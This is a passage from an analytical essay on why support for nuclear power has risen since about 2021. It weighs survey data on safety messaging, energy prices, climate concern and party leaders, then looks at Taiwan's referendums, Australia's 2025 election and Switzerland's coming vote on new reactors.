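Bisconti's 2026 survey is further evidence that information about safety did little to raise support. Her respondents felt less informed about nuclear energy than those surveyed a year earlier, yet more of them favoured it. Supporters mainly gave clean air and the climate, low cost and reliability as their reasons. Safety was not among the main reasons, although "no pollution" overlaps with the case against coal. Opponents mostly mentioned danger.

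Bisconti also showed people eight statements in favour of nuclear energy, four of them about safety. People rated the statements highly, but the share strongly in favour rose only from 30% to 33%. Her chart of power plants' reliability had raised that share by 15 points the year before. She suspects that the safety messages may have reminded people of danger, and she advises campaigners not to begin with them.

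None of these surveys included a question about whether coal kills more people than nuclear power, so they don't show whether more Americans believe this now than in 2018.

### Prices and supply

Bisconti writes that support for nuclear energy has historically been highest when people are worried about energy. In her 2026 survey, 40% of people called energy a very serious problem, and 44% of that group strongly favoured nuclear energy, compared with 20% of everyone else. Worry about energy could increase support for nuclear power, but support could also increase reported worry, since people who want more reactors have a reason to call the energy problem serious.

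The timing of changes in support is better evidence. Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear energy a year after the Fukushima accident. Support fell to 44% in 2016, when petrol was cheap and there had been no new accident. It was still only 51% in March 2022, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine was driving up fuel prices. It reached 55% a year later and 61% in 2025, when electricity bills were rising and utilities expected heavy demand from data centres.

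Two surveys for the European Union, cited by the World Nuclear Association, asked whether nuclear energy would have a positive effect on people's lives over the next 20 years. The share saying yes rose in 24 of 35 countries between 2021 and 2024, as Europe lost most of its Russian gas. In Radiant's 2023 survey, people in Germany, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, which had all cut back nuclear power for political reasons, were more likely to expect lower bills from nuclear energy than from any other source in the survey.

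Fear of a shortage after the price shock doesn't fully explain the rise in support. In Gallup's other question, the share wanting more emphasis on nuclear power had already risen seven points by March 2021, before the shock. And if people simply feared a shortage, they should have wanted more of every fuel, but the share wanting more emphasis on natural gas fell seven points between 2021 and 2026. People may have blamed gas for the high prices, or thought reactors were more dependable.

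### Climate, parties and memory

Concern about the climate is a poor explanation for the rise in American support for nuclear power. If it had driven the rise, wind and solar power should have gained support too, but support for both fell. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide, but 53% of respondents in Radiant's survey thought that nuclear energy produced a fair amount or a great deal of greenhouse gas. In most of the 20 countries, the people most concerned about the climate were among the least supportive of nuclear energy.

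Gallup said in 2025 that the rise in support reflected growing openness to nuclear power as a low-emission source, mostly among Republicans and independents. This is odd, because Republicans were then turning away from wind and solar power, which are also low-emission sources. Climate concern may have influenced Democrats more. The share of Democrats who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power rose by ten points between 2021 and 2026, to 42%, and they still strongly favour wind and solar power.

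Party leaders could also explain the change among Democrats, since President Biden signed a subsidy for existing reactors in 2022. President Trump ordered a large expansion of nuclear power in 2025, but support had already risen in both parties by then. Polls by the Pew Research Center found that the share in favour of more nuclear plants rose from 51% to 69% among Republicans between 2016 and 2025, and from 38% to 52% among Democrats. Leaders of both parties may have persuaded their voters, or noticed that the voters had already changed their minds.

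The cost-benefit argument, if it had any effect, may have worked through leaders. A legislator or an environmental campaigner has more reason than an ordinary voter to study death rates. If the figures convinced enough of them, their supporters could have followed without hearing about deaths per terawatt-hour. Polls of the general public can't rule this out.

American support for nuclear power held up for a year or two after Fukushima and then declined for several more, whereas the theory that memories faded predicts a sharp fall and then a slow recovery. The evidence by age is mixed. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 50% of adults under 35 favoured a local plant, compared with 39% of those aged 55 and over. But the under-35s were the least likely of the three age groups to want more emphasis on nuclear power, and ecoAmerica found the strongest support among people over 65, who are old enough to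 remember Three Mile Island.

Energy prices and supply fit the timing best, and party leaders are a plausible second explanation. But this evidence is only about timing, and several possible causes arrived together. In the United States, fuel prices jumped and Congress subsidised reactors in the same year. A controlled test would need a similar country where prices had stayed low, but gas prices rose across most of the world.

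### Taiwan

Unlike a poll, a referendum forces people to choose. Taiwan has held several on nuclear power since 2018. A proposal passes if yes votes outnumber no votes and equal at least a quarter of the electorate. The table covers three of these referendums and is based on Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) and, for 2026, on a preliminary count. It leaves out the December 2021 referendum, in which voters rejected a proposal to start up the mothballed Lungmen plant.

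| Vote | Proposal | In favour, among valid votes | In favour, among the whole electorate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for closing all reactors | 59.5% | About 30% | Passed |
| August 2025 | Keep the Maanshan plant running if regulators find it safe | 74.2% | 21.7% | Failed |
| November 2026 | Use nuclear power to help the economy and end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | 62.0% | 37.2% | Passed |

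The 2025 proposal won the largest majority but failed. The 2026 proposal passed with a smaller majority because turnout more than doubled, from 29.5% to 62.8%. The 2018 and 2026 votes are the fairer comparison because both were held on the same day as local elections, while the 2025 vote was held on its own. The majority grew by only 2.5 points between 2018 and 2026, although the questions differed.

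The reported arguments in Taiwan in 2026 were mainly about supply and growth. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the opposition Kuomintang and a smaller ally said nuclear power would keep electricity stable and affordable, particularly for semiconductor makers and artificial intelligence. The ballot question described nuclear power as a way to "revitalise the economy", which gave voters little reason to think about its costs.

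A comparison with coal would have favored nuclear power. Joule Post calculates that Maanshan's two reactors could produce about 15 terawatt-hours a year. At European death rates per terawatt-hour, replacing that much coal power would save roughly 370 lives a year, and replacing that much gas power would save about 40.

Voters may not have weighed any of these arguments closely. In ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, said that he had barely seen the subject in the campaign and that the Kuomintang wanted it on the ballot to bring out its own voters. If he is right, party loyalty explains much of the result.

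The 2018 vote did not save any reactors. Voters removed the deadline from the law, but two months later the economy minister ruled out extending or restarting any plant, and the last reactor closed in May 2025 when its licence expired. The 2026 vote may have more effect. Parliament has since allowed licences of up to 60 years, and regulators have approved a plan for restarting Maanshan. The government must also act on a successful referendum and cannot reverse the policy for two years (陳, 2026, *743萬票同意 廢除非核家園公投通過*). But the cabinet still requires safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus before any restart, and deciding whether there is a consensus can take a long time.

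### Australia

Australian law bans nuclear power. Before the May 2025 election, the conservative opposition under Peter Dutton promised to lift the ban and build government-owned reactors at seven sites, most of them old coal plants. Labor won in a landslide, and Dutton lost his seat.

In Radiant's 2023 survey, 40% of Australians supported nuclear power and 36% opposed it. But a general question doesn't measure support for a plan with specific sites and a price. A 2024 poll for the Australian Conservation Foundation, an environmental group that opposes nuclear power, found that 26% of women thought nuclear power would be good for the country, compared with 51% of men.

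Both sides argued mainly about money. The opposition published modelling that put the cost of its plan at A$331 billion, and it claimed this was far cheaper than Labor's plan. Labor said the reactors would cost A$600 billion and take too long.

Comparing the death rates of nuclear power and coal was awkward for the opposition. Its reactors would have replaced coal plants, but the first would not have opened before the mid-2030s, and the old plants would have had to run longer in the meantime. The government's Climate Change Authority estimated that this would add about two billion tonnes of emissions by 2050. Labor's alternative was wind and solar power, which are about as safe as nuclear power. A voter who accepted all the death rates could therefore have seen them as a reason to vote against the reactors.

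Nuclear power was only one issue in the election. Voters were also worried about the cost of living, and many disliked Dutton or associated him with Donald Trump. Nuclear power did not win him the election, but the result does not show how many votes it lost him.

### Switzerland

Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017. In June 2026 parliament voted to lift the ban as a counter-proposal to a popular initiative called "Stop the Blackout", according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). Opponents then collected 131,800 signatures to put the change to a vote. The vote will take place on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

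The Swiss debate over new reactors is about winter electricity. Switzerland had to import about 6.8 terawatt-hours last winter, a fifth of what it used, and it will need to import more as its existing reactors close. Supporters of new reactors argue that solar power cannot fill the gap. In Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026), the president of the Greens calls nuclear power outdated and overpriced and objects to leaving radioactive waste to future generations. Priska Wismer-Felder, a member of parliament from the Centre Party, says the country can spend each franc only once and should spend it on renewables.

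Switzerland has no coal plants to replace, so deaths per terawatt-hour matter less there than in Germany or Taiwan, although some of its imported electricity comes from coal and gas plants abroad. Wismer-Felder's objection is itself a cost-benefit argument, because she compares what the same money would buy. If voters lift the ban, a company will still have to decide, after the overruns at Flamanville, that a reactor is worth building, and persuade a Swiss town to accept it.
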